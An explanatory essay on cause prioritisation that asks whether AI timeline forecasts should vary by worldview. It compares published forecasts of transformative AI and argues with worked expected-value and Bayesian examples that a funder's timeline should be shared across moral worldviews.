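# Should AI timeline assumptions depend on worldview in cause prioritisation?

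## Background: worldviews, timelines and the choice to be made

A charitable funder that works on several problems may have a global health team that plans for 2050 and an AI team that plans for 2030. When the health team saves a child from malaria, it counts the decades of schooling, work and income that follow, and assumes those decades will look much like the last few. The AI team expects AI to have transformed the economy before that child starts school. The same board approves both budgets, which raises the question of whether both teams can be right to plan as they do.

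Cause prioritisation means comparing problem areas or projects to decide where money or work does the most good. Coefficient Giving (2025), a large grantmaker, chooses causes by their importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little philanthropic money already goes to them) and tractability (how much more progress funding can bring). Most prioritisation work, though, goes into finding the best projects within one area. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, calculated in 2026 that only 2% of the prioritisation resources in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good with limited means, went to comparisons across causes in 2025. With so few resources going to these comparisons, teams in different areas could assume different AI timelines for years before anyone noticed.

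The dates are for the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasters also use other milestones, some stricter and some looser, so a date is of little use without the milestone's definition. A timeline is a probability distribution over such dates, made up of credences, or degrees of belief between 0 and 1. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might have a credence of 0.3 that TAI arrives by the end of 2030, 0.6 by 2040 and 0.75 by 2050, leaving 0.25 for later dates and never. Published timelines differ by decades.

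Under this invented timeline, the two teams can plan for different dates without disagreeing about the forecast. The AI team may plan for 2030 because its grants matter most if TAI comes early, while the health team may plan for 2050 because its grants have their full effect only if ordinary life goes on that long. But their expected value calculations would be inconsistent with a shared forecast if the AI team treated TAI as certain by 2030 and the health team treated it as impossible before 2050. A board that compared those results would be relying on incompatible forecasts.

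That looks like a plain mistake. But some large funders put up with incompatible assumptions on other matters, and do so on purpose.

### Worldview diversification

Worldview diversification comes from Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and has helped its founding donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away more than $4 billion. *Worldview Diversification* (Karnofsky, 2016), by the organisation's co-founder, defines a worldview as a set of highly debatable beliefs, perhaps impossible to evaluate, that favour a certain kind of giving. The best use of money by far is well-evidenced charities for the global poor under one worldview, farm animal welfare under another, and reducing global catastrophic risks under a third. A funder who diversifies puts significant resources behind each worldview it finds highly plausible. The shares need not be equal,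 and Karnofsky did not specify what they should be.

The list of worldviews has changed since. The plan in Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* (Good Ventures is Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation) was to divide the money into three buckets and to imagine each bucket as a different person with different values, free to spend its share by its own lights. One bucket gave very high value to the long-term future; the other two had a nearer horizon and parted over whether animals count. The current statement, Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification*, has four worldviews:

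- Global Health and Wellbeing, with its preference for evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- Global Catastrophic Risk, which concerns improbable events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit what humanity can become.
- Scientific and Technological Progress, which relies on improvements in discovery and innovation that compound.
- The Animal-Inclusive worldview, which extends moral concern to other animals.

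Karnofsky makes a serious numerical case against dividing money in this way. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, estimated at the time that its top charity could save a year of human life for about $100 by preventing malaria. Open Philanthropy estimated that corporate campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gains two years of life that is 25% better, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 hen-years, at one cent each. Someone who values a hen's year as highly as a person's must then rate the campaigns about 10,000 times as good as the malaria charity. Someone who values the person's year 100 times as highly still prefers the campaigns by a factor of 100, and someone who thinks that hens do not suffer in a way that matters finds them worthless. The two options are about equally good only within a narrow range of moral weights.

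One worldview is probably a far better guide than the rest, and a funder might back its best guess. If following a worldview has even a 1% chance of doing 10,000 times as much good as the alternative, it is worth 100 times as much in expectation. Investors spread their money because ruin is especially bad for them, but a foundation doesn't go bankrupt if its grants achieve nothing. Open Philanthropy also aimed to be risk neutral, which means caring only about the expected amount of good.

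Karnofsky's expected-value reply relies on diminishing returns. He guessed that in fields such as farm animal welfare or AI risk, once a funder was already giving tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times as much money would accomplish only about twice as much. Suppose there are ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others, and the money is divided into ten equal shares. If one share achieves one unit under each of the other nine worldviews, putting all ten shares into the best one achieves 5 × 2 = 10 units, while putting one share into each achieves more, 5 + 9 = 14.

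On the same assumptions, however, if one worldview is *k* times as good as the others, giving it everything yields 2*k* and an even spread yields *k* + 9, so the funder does better to concentrate once *k* exceeds 9. The hen campaigns, at 100 to 10,000 times, are well above that threshold. Karnofsky accepts that the argument holds only between worldviews of reasonably similar expected value. He tends to think the plausible ones are roughly similar, partly because he doubts the methods that produce such enormous ratios, but he admits that this kind of doubt is hard to model formally.

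His other main argument doesn't need a common scale. He imagines the worldviews as people whose values would still differ after any amount of learning or reflection, and considers what deal they would make before knowing who would hold the money. They might agree that whoever ends up with vastly more than the others will fund everyone's most important causes up to the point of diminishing returns. On the figures above, a worldview that gets the money gives up half of what it could have done for its own cause, but it would gain far more than that if the money went to another. Good Ventures likens this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree to split the winnings.

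Coefficient Giving now considers the moral argument the strongest. It holds that its worldviews are often incommensurable, meaning that they have no obvious shared scale, because they disagree about what kind of thing matters as well as how much. It therefore divides money mainly by how credible each worldview seems overall, and accepts that this will not maximise impact by any single standard. It calls the philosophical premise controversial and does not claim that it is obviously correct.

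Diversification also has practical benefits. A funder with experienced staff in several fields can move quickly when its views change, whether about AI timelines or about values. It can advise donors who do not share its best guess. It can also learn about its own judgement, because if it backs ten long shots and none succeeds, it has some reason to think that it is choosing badly. Most of these benefits depend on being a large funder. Karnofsky did not recommend diversification to an individual who gives $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

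### The parts of a worldview

Karnofsky observed from the start that uncertainty between worldviews combines uncertainty about facts, morality and method, and that these can be very difficult to separate. Rethink Priorities likewise defines a worldview as a coherent bundle of moral and empirical commitments together with an approach to risk and uncertainty, and worldviews in its model can include a discount for near-term AI catastrophe. Deciding where a timeline belongs requires separating these components.

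Moral weights set how much one good counts against another, such as a year of a hen's life against a year of a person's, or a doubled income against a year of life. They also include any view on whether later benefits count for less than earlier ones, which is easy to confuse with a timeline. Two donors might both give half weight to benefits in 2050, one because the benefits are distant in time and the other because there is an even chance that AI will have made them irrelevant by then. The first has made a value judgement and the second a forecast, so only the second should change the weight in response to news about AI.

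Two donors can agree exactly about the odds and the value of a life and still choose differently because their attitudes to risk differ. Offered a choice between saving ten lives for certain and a 1-in-100 chance of saving 2,000, a risk-neutral donor takes the gamble because its expected value is twenty lives, while a cautious donor takes the certain ten.

Standards of evidence determine which estimates a person is willing to act on. In one of Karnofsky's examples, two people have different worldviews despite sharing the same values. Both accept total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, and both think the far future matters overwhelmingly. One works on global catastrophic risks. The other believes that our effects on the far future are prohibitively hard to predict, so prefers to improve the world in measurable, robustly good ways.

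Finally, there are beliefs about facts, such as the cost of averting a death from malaria or the number of hens a campaign will spare. These beliefs may matter more than the usual labels suggest. *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, an online essay, argues that the real disagreements are over how far to trust explicit estimates of expected value, and over how the total value of improving human lives, including knock-on effects, compares with the value of reducing suffering. It treats these as largely empirical questions. It rejects the familiar divisions between people who care about animals and people who do not, and between the present and the future, and it recasts global health work as a reliable way to increase humanity's capabilities.

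One reader of the essay objected that a fund devoted to human capacity would choose people by their future ability to contribute, and might well drop those in extreme poverty. Another said that many people fund global health because they value saving lives, and treat any later benefits as a bonus. The author replied to the first objection that saving lives in poor countries costs so much less that priorities would change less than the objection suggests. The second objection seems harder to answer as a description of why donors give. But to the extent that the case for global health does depend on knock-on effects, it depends on a forecast of the coming decades, and so on AI.

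A timeline is a factual belief about when, if ever, transformative AI (TAI) will arrive. A person's moral views, such as how much they care about the welfare of hens, have no bearing on when that happens. Two people who agree on every moral question may still have timelines twenty years apart, and sharing a timeline doesn't require any moral agreement.

People can therefore reasonably dispute whether a timeline belongs in the bundle. Karnofsky's and Rethink Priorities' definitions of a worldview both allow for factual beliefs, and Coefficient Giving says that the judgement calls behind its worldviews involve different empirical beliefs. Standards of evidence also affect how a person reads the evidence about AI, since someone who distrusts speculative models of the far future may distrust speculative models of TAI for the same reason. But the moral argument for dividing the money applies to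 values that no further learning would reconcile, whereas new evidence can help resolve disagreements about forecasts. By 2031 everyone will know much more about whether a forecast of TAI by 2030 was right. Karnofsky's expected-value argument does treat worldviews as guesses that could be mistaken, and a date for TAI fits easily into that argument, but as one more uncertain quantity to which a funder can assign probabilities. Neither Karnofsky nor Coefficient Giving attaches a date for TAI to any particular worldview.

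### Where the timeline could go

Anyone who builds a comparison between causes has to put the timeline somewhere, and there are three basic designs.

- **A shared timeline:** the modeller settles on one distribution over dates, and every worldview uses it.
- **Worldview-specific timelines:** each worldview comes with its own distribution, just as it comes with its own moral weights and attitude to risk.
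- **Every moral view crossed with every timeline:** the modeller lists the moral views and the timelines separately, pairs each with each, and assigns a credence to every pair.

Suppose the funder with the two teams has a credence of 0.6 in a moral view that puts present people first and 0.4 in one that puts the long-term future first. It also considers two timelines for TAI, one centred on 2030 and one on 2050, and finds them equally likely. Under the shared design, it applies an equal blend of the two timelines to both moral views. Under the worldview-specific design, it might pair the present-first view with the 2050 timeline and the future-first view with the 2030 timeline, which is roughly what its teams already do. Crossing the moral views with the timelines produces four combinations. If moral views and timelines are independent, the present-first view has a credence of 0.3 with each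 timeline and the future-first view 0.2 with each. Half of the total credence then falls on the two combinations that neither team represents, which are the present-first view with the 2030 timeline and the future-first view with the 2050 timeline.

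## How timeline estimates differ, and what the differences come from

Real timelines are at least as far apart as the invented ones in that example, which centred on 2030 and 2050. In spring 2026 the median expert on a large forecasting panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) around 2050. By November a small group of specialist forecasters gave AI that can automate all white-collar work a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Part of that gap is real disagreement about the future, and part arises because the two groups answered different questions, months apart, under different assumptions.

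### Making forecasts comparable

Beside every date, a modeller needs to record the milestone, any condition attached to the forecast, and when the forecaster made it.

People use "timelines" to mean the time until different milestones. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz lists the time until an AI system has particular capabilities, until AI has some effect in the physical world, until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and until everyone is dead. A company could have a system that outperforms its own researchers well before AI affects work at a clinic or a farm.

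The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, forecasts several milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** an AI that can take over AI research entirely, including the choice of which experiments to run.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

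The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which surveys AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records at predicting world events), uses a different milestone. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

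The conditions that forecasts assume are easier to miss. The AI Futures Project now forecasts what will happen if AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it down. Until August 2026, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, while some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none.

The table below also includes two other often-quoted forecasts. One is from Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions. The AGI figure in the table for Metaculus comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. The other forecast is from a 2023 survey of AI researchers by AI Impacts, a research group.

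| Forecaster | Made | Milestone | Condition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | No substantial deliberate slowdown | Likely during 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, quoted by Mowshowitz | November 2026 | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project | August 2026 | Automated Coder | Progress as fast as is technically feasible | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 |
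| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Dates assume that this happens before 2100 | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | Dates assume that this happens before 2100 | 80% before 2100; if so, 50% by 2047 |
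| Metaculus, from a reader of the AI Futures Project | September 2026 | AGI, wording not given | None given | Median February 2033 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Science continues without major disruption | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | Science continues without major disruption | Median 2116 |

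Metaculus has more than one question about general AI, with different criteria, so a modeller should check the wording before using the February 2033 date. Halstead's figures are out of date, because the group now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and its model places an Automated Coder before that.

Estimates in the AI Impacts survey depended heavily on wording. The medians for automating every task and automating every occupation were 69 years apart, though the two sound like nearly the same achievement. Researchers' answers also varied greatly depending on whether they were asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year at which it would reach a given probability. A gap as large as 69 years can arise without any difference in values, or even in beliefs about AI, since this one came from a single survey.

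### Working through a conversion

FRI's headline date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gives that an 80% chance. Without the assumption, the probability by 2050 is about 40% (0.8 × 0.5). The same calculation gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065.

It also moves the median from 2050 to around 2057. The unconditional probability reaches 50% when the conditional one reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065. A modeller who used 2050 as the unconditional median would be about seven years too early by the panel's numbers.

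The result is only approximate, because an expert who is confident that AGI will arrive this century probably also expects it sooner, and multiplying one group median by another ignores that link. Multiplying each expert's own figures and then taking the median would be better. The experts were also forecasting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be later than its actual arrival. Questions about other people's answers are easy to misreport, and the institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its post launching the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, after an error involving a survey question framed this way.

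Even the converted figure of 40% by 2050 can't be compared directly with Halstead's 60% by January 2030 for an Automated Coder, so the two don't show that he disagreed with the panel by more than twenty years. An Automated Coder replaces one occupation at one company, which need not sell the system to anyone else. FRI's AGI must also match very good lawyers, accountants and managers, at a limited price. Someone could consistently believe that AI will replace the programmers at a leading lab by 2030 and that the remaining occupations will take another twenty years.

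TED-AI is a closer match to FRI's AGI. It requires more skill, since the comparison is with top experts, but it has no price limit and doesn't have to be on sale. The AI Futures Project's 35–65% probability of TED-AI before 2028 assumes no deliberate slowdown. Suppose a modeller takes 50%, the middle of that range, puts the chance of a slowdown at one in three, and thinks a slowdown would cut the probability to 5%. The unconditional probability is then ⅔ × 50% + ⅓ × 5% = 35%. The panel gives about 20% for AGI by 2039. The forecasters who expect AI soonest therefore give a higher probability for a date more than ten years earlier, and no adjustment for definitions or conditions looks large enough to explain the difference.

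### New evidence and how people read it

Some of the remaining difference is due to timing. FRI's panel answered in April and May 2026. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on the pace of research at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though METR would not have been surprised by any multiple from 1.3 to 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project moved his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and the group named the METR report as the biggest single influence on its new forecasts.

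A smaller shift came earlier in the year, when Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A comparison of one worldview's timeline from January with another's from November could easily show a gap of a year or more that was due only to when the forecasts were made.

But the same news shifts some people's estimates more than others'. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, which then redacted the most important evidence from their report as proprietary. A sceptic of rapid self-improvement in AI complained that the report left out too much. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust METR's judgement without seeing its data, which will be easier for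 those who already expected rapid acceleration.

Recent forecasting records give some reason to think that the later dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with what various groups had predicted. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it. FRI's survey provides a small example. The experts' median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would be able to complete software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours on this measure.

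Eighteen months is a short record, though, and Todd scored predictions about AI capabilities. A person could underestimate progress on software benchmarks and still be right that most occupations will take decades to automate.

### Extrapolation and its inputs

The AI Futures Project makes its forecasts mainly by extrapolating trends. Its simplest model uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the quantity that doubles at a steady rate in the model is uplift minus 1. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when an Automated Coder arrives. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the arrival around May 2028.

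The weak point is the starting value, the present uplift. One METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, while an April survey of Anthropic's staff averaged 4. METR thought its figure was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and Kokotajlo thinks Anthropic's staff probably overestimate. If everything else in the model stays the same, a present uplift of 4 brings the Automated Coder forward to about September 2027, and 1.04 delays it until about April 2030. Disagreement about how useful AI is today can therefore lead to timelines that differ by two and a half years.

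The group also extrapolates from the length of tasks that AI can complete and from the revenue of the leading AI company. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave basically the same answer, and this made him slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if separate teams had produced it, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method. They acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

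Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects the data behind such extrapolations. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, which favours tidy problems over the messy ones that people face at work. He relies instead on figures from OpenAI and Google about how their staff use AI. He finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic because it has not released figures of the same detail and quality. METR's report is about Anthropic, so the two sides are to some extent describing different companies. Comparable data from Anthropic could settle some of this disagreement.

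Other forecasters start from base rates, asking how often predictions of this kind have come true. Cotra (2021), in *AMA*, a question-and-answer session from her time as a researcher at Open Philanthropy, explained why this is less decisive than it sounds. The difficulty of predicting the future is a reason to spread probability more widely, including over the next few years, but the bad record of predictions that something extraordinary will happen very soon is a reason to put less probability on those years. One reader suggested combining the two by spreading the distribution out, with more of the weight on later dates. Cotra agreed that this was fair and said she often made her distributions wider than felt reasonable to her.

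A donor whose worldview leads them to want strong evidence, such as measured results, has a better reason to accept a wide range of dates than a late one. They may well prefer Naam's workplace data to a curve that runs several years beyond the last observation, but they might also distrust a forecast of 2050, because it is an extrapolation too.

### Disagreements about outlook

Cotra sorted disagreements about timelines by how people might resolve them. If Bob thinks Alice's timeline is too long, he may know a fact that she doesn't, for example about progress in computer hardware, in which case she will often just adopt his number. Or he may have modelled something in detail that she only guessed at, such as how AI companies reinvest their revenue. Bob can usually make progress with her in this case, though she may hesitate because the errors in her model could roughly cancel out. Or they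 may have the same facts and similar models but different intuitions about how much weight each consideration deserves. Cotra thought this third kind caused most of the large and lasting disagreements, and that it can be hard to separate from dozens of other differences in background assumptions, outlook and worldview.

Cotra's "worldview" is mostly a set of beliefs about how the world works, so her point is weaker support than it sounds for giving each worldview its own timeline. Her example was her own disagreement with Kokotajlo, whose median in 2021 was around 2032, against 2050 in her report. She suspected that he gave less weight than she did to the efficiency of markets. She reasoned that if AI were close to transforming the economy, it should already be earning more money. She also thought that he took the possibility of a sudden leap in AI progress more seriously. Kokotajlo said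 that her account was pretty accurate, but that for him other evidence, such as the recent successes of deep learning, mostly cancelled out the evidence from markets. Neither of them mentioned the moral importance of future people or of animals.

Even such deep disagreements can narrow. Cotra's intuitions in 2021 were hard to argue with, but five years of AI progress evidently shifted them somewhat. By November 2026 Cotra, now at METR, was saying that some of the evidence, taken naively, implied extreme superintelligence within a year.

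Comparing Kokotajlo's forecasts with Lifland's is close to a controlled comparison, because they work at the same organisation, use the same model, and are both alarmed about where AI is heading. Their forecasts still differed for years. In an earlier AI Futures Project post, Lifland attributed much of the gap between their Automated Coder forecasts to a "pure vibes-level difference" about where progress in coding was leading. For the period after full automation of coding, he attributed the gap mainly to one parameter, the speed at which AI gets better at choosing research directions, which Kokotajlo set at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1.

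A reader of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's predictions for TED-AI had not converged, even though Kokotajlo's date was less than two and a half years away. Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Three months later, METR's report led him to predict a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, as his colleagues did. His values presumably did not change between August and November. This shows that people with similar concerns can disagree by years and that evidence can bring them together, though it doesn't prove that values have no effect on anyone's timeline.

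Disagreement between people is also only part of the uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that disagreement among experts and the uncertainty within each expert's forecasts each accounted for roughly half of the total variation across the panel's questions. Two people with medians of 2035 and 2050 may each give substantial probability to the other's date, and a model that represents each person's forecast by a single year omits this.

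### Why AI workers might have shorter timelines

The funder from the earlier example may well notice that its AI staff expect TAI sooner than its health staff do. A survey of people's favourite causes and timelines might find the same pattern across the whole field. People choose their cause partly because of their timeline, so this pattern would not by itself show that caring about the long-term future leads people to shorter timelines.

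Suppose 1,000 people are choosing a career. Half have short timelines and half have long ones, and this has nothing to do with their values. Of the 500 with short timelines, 40% go into AI safety because the problem seems urgent, compared with 10% of the 500 with long timelines. AI safety then has 200 people with short timelines and 50 with long ones, so 80% of its workers have short timelines. Among the 750 people in other causes, 300 have short timelines, which is 40%. In a survey, AI safety workers would be twice as likely as the others to expect TAI soon, even though nobody's values influenced their forecast.

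It is unclear how strong this effect is in practice. In the 2021 session, Kokotajlo suspected that even moving everyone's median from 2050 to 2032 would not change much, because people choose their work mainly for other reasons, such as how tractable a problem is and how well it suits them. Cotra agreed that the effect on many individuals could be surprisingly small. But she thought that many others, especially people early in their careers, would and should change their plans substantially, and that the difference would matter to Open Philanthropy's priorities.

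Working in AI safety may also change a person's timelines, because they spend the day among people who follow each new model closely and take short timelines seriously. Mother Jones describes the field as a small world, dominated by a circle of nonprofits whose main concern is existential risk. Its members also rely on one another's judgement. Kokotajlo, for instance, chose a doubling time of five months for coding uplift, longer than his own reading of the data suggested, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher. Such deference is often a sensible way to forecast, but it makes ten short timelines from the same circle weaker evidence than ten from people who have never met.

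The AI Futures Project ran into a related problem when it checked a prediction in *AI 2027* about how prominent AI would be in the public mind. The survey it used showed no rise, but the forecasters felt that AI was much more prominent than a year before. A reader objected that they mostly met people already inclined to react to AI news. One forecaster conceded that people who knew nothing else should trust the survey over the group's impressions.

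Values could still have some influence. A person who fears an AI catastrophe may look harder for signs that it is close, and a person who has spent twenty years protecting children from malaria may be reluctant to believe that those children will grow up in an unrecognisable world. A single survey of people's causes and timelines can't separate these effects from career choice or the influence of colleagues, because all of them produce the same correlation. Researchers would need to ask people for their timelines before they chose a field, and again after some had moved into AI work and others had not. If those who moved into AI already had shorter timelines, that would suggest that timelines influenced career choice. If people who started with the same timelines came to disagree after joining different fields, their work or their colleagues would be the more likely cause. To test for an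 effect of values, researchers would have to compare people with different moral views who had the same timelines at the start, worked in the same field and had seen the same evidence.

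## Whether a timeline may differ between worldviews

If researchers ran that comparison and found that caring more about future generations leads people to expect TAI sooner, the result would help explain their forecasts. It would not justify building the same pattern into a funder's model, because people's values can influence their beliefs without justifying them. A funder who gives each worldview its own timeline needs an argument that the forecast ought to change with the worldview.

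### Beliefs and values as separate inputs

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, takes two inputs: a credence in each way the world might turn out, and a value for each result. If the only uncertainty is whether TAI arrives by a certain date, the expected value of a project is

P(TAI) × value if TAI arrives + (1 − P(TAI)) × value if it does not.

A donor who comes to care more about hens should raise both values in this formula for a project that helps hens. She has no reason to change P(TAI), because she has learned nothing about AI. A surprising report from an AI company may change P(TAI), but it gives her no reason to change her view of how much a hen's suffering matters.

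Podgorski (2020), in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*, illustrates empirical uncertainty with a poker player who doesn't know whether her opponent is bluffing, and moral uncertainty with a diner who must choose between chicken and falafel without knowing whether animals have moral status. Uncertainty about the date of TAI is empirical, like the poker player's. Nobody knows the date, but it is the same for every worldview.

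Coefficient Giving thinks the best argument for dividing money between worldviews rests on disagreements about values, which more evidence would not settle. A disagreement about the date of TAI is about facts. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a philosophy paper that defends dividing resources in proportion to credence, considers whether the appeal of proportional division is just a bias, like that of savers who put four-fifths of their money into stocks because their provider offers four stock funds and one bond fund. The author replies that his intuitions in favour of proportional division are far more robust for moral uncertainty than for factual uncertainty. One philosopher's intuitions are modest evidence, but these don't support dividing money between forecasts.

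Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) seems to have treated timelines as a question for the whole organisation. Cotra described the history in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. In 2016 Karnofsky thought a 10% probability of transformative AI within 20 years was reasonable, and this was an important part of the case for working on AI at all. Two or three years later, when the organisation was deciding which worldviews would receive most of its planned growth in giving, timelines seemed to Cotra the most urgent empirical question that could affect the budget. A separate timeline for each worldview would have helped little with that decision.

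### What it costs to use incompatible forecasts

Suppose a funder is choosing between two projects. The fast project would yield 100 units of good for the whole budget, whatever happens with AI. The slow project would yield 200 units for the whole budget if TAI has not arrived by 2032, and nothing otherwise.

The funder divides the budget equally between two teams. One puts a 60% chance on TAI arriving by 2032, so it values the slow project at 40% × 200 = 80 and picks the fast one. The other puts the chance at 10%, so it values the slow project at 90% × 200 = 180 and picks it. Each team has reasoned correctly from its own forecast.

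The funder finds the two forecasts equally credible, so its own credence is their average, 35%. The slow project is then worth 65% × 200 = 130. The even split is worth 115, halfway between the fast project's 100 and the slow project's 130, so the funder loses 15 units by letting each team use its own timeline. The two projects are equally good when the probability of TAI is 50%, so the whole budget should go into the slow project below that probability and into the fast one above it.

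This conclusion holds even if the teams' goals have no common scale. Suppose one team helps farm animals and the other fights malaria, and each has a fast and a slow project in its own field, with the payoffs above measured in its own units. If the animal team is the one that expects TAI soon, it picks its fast project and gets 100, when by the funder's forecast it could have had 130 from the slow one. Switching to the slow project would do more for animals and take nothing from the malaria team, so the funder can recognise the loss without comparing benefits to animals with benefits to people.

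An even split could still be right for other reasons. The slow project might be able to use only half the money, or the funder might be cautious. The split yields 50 units if TAI arrives by 2032 and 150 if it doesn't, while putting everything into the slow project yields 0 or 200. Some funders would give up 15 units in expectation to guarantee at least 50. A funder with a single forecast of 35% can weigh both considerations and choose the proportions for those reasons, rather than because the team that expects TAI soon happens to control half the budget.

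An AI team that uses the same timeline forecast as other teams may still concentrate on early dates if its work would do more good if AI arrived early than if it arrived late.

### How a forecast can change the ethics

Bundling moral views with timelines causes a second problem, which appears when the evidence changes. Suppose a funder has a credence of 50% in a worldview it calls "longtermist, short timelines" and 50% in "present-focused, long timelines". Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the long-term future matter most. The funder then sees evidence about AI that is three times as likely if short timelines are correct as if long ones are. By Bayes' rule, its credence in the first bundle should become

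(0.5 × 3) ÷ (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1) = 75%.

The funder can only become more confident in short timelines by becoming more confident in the whole bundle, so its credence in longtermism also rises from 50% to 75%. If it divides $100 million in proportion to its credences, it moves $25 million from present people to the long-term future because, say, AI agents finished some programming tasks sooner than expected, even though nobody has offered any argument about the importance of future people. Equally strong evidence for long timelines, perhaps from a disappointing product launch, would have cut its credence in longtermism to 25%.

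Pairing each moral view with each timeline removes this problem. If the funder initially treats moral views and timelines as independent, each combination starts with a probability of 25%, and the same evidence has the following effect.

| Moral view | Timeline | Credence before | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longtermist | Short | 25% | 37.5% |
| Longtermist | Long | 25% | 12.5% |
| Present-focused | Short | 25% | 37.5% |
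| Present-focused | Long | 25% | 12.5% |

The credence in short timelines rises to 75%, as it should, and the credence in longtermism stays at 50%.

This relies on the starting credences being independent. If the funder had put 40% on each of the two original bundles and 10% on each of the two new combinations, the same evidence would have raised its credence in longtermism to 65%. But it would have had to state and defend those four numbers. With only two bundles, it may never notice that it has given the other two combinations no credence.

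Rethink Priorities' model can represent combinations of this kind. An example in *How the Donor Compass model works* pairs one set of moral weights with two attitudes to risk and enters the results as separate worldviews, with credences of 80% and 20%. Under the simplest aggregation method, each worldview controls its share of $10 million, so $8 million goes to GiveWell and $2 million to a biosecurity fund.

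A modeller who treated timelines this way would avoid the second problem but bring back the first. Within each moral view, the short-timeline entry's share would go to the fast project and the long-timeline entry's share would go to the slow one, so the total would again be worth 115. To get 130, the modeller has to average over the timelines within each moral view before dividing the money between moral views.

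News about AI can still be a good reason to move money from one moral view to another. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra described "fairness agreements", a version of Karnofsky's imagined deal in which each worldview receives a third of the money before anyone knows the relevant facts. The longtermist would probably agree to give up money if the world turned out to be very safe, in return for more if it turned out to be dangerous. A funder could likewise agree now to give longtermist work more money if AI risk proves larger or more tractable than the funder expects.

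Cotra suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money in this way, partly because it is hard to say what each worldview would have expected beforehand. Under such an agreement the $25 million might move after all, because it could do more for longtermist aims, even though the funder's credence in longtermism stayed at 50%. The parties would also need a shared forecast, or they could disagree about whether AI risk had turned out larger than expected.

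### A test for dependence

Let T be the claim that TAI arrives by 2032, and W the claim that a certain worldview is correct. P(T given W) is the credence the funder should have in T supposing W is true. It equals P(T) exactly when T and W are independent, meaning that learning W would be no evidence about T. Independence is symmetric, so learning T would be no evidence about W either, which is why evidence about AI should not have changed the credence in longtermism.

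An AI timeline will normally be the same whether or not one assumes a purely moral worldview. For example, the claim that a hen's suffering matters as much as a person's implies nothing about computer chips, algorithms or investment.

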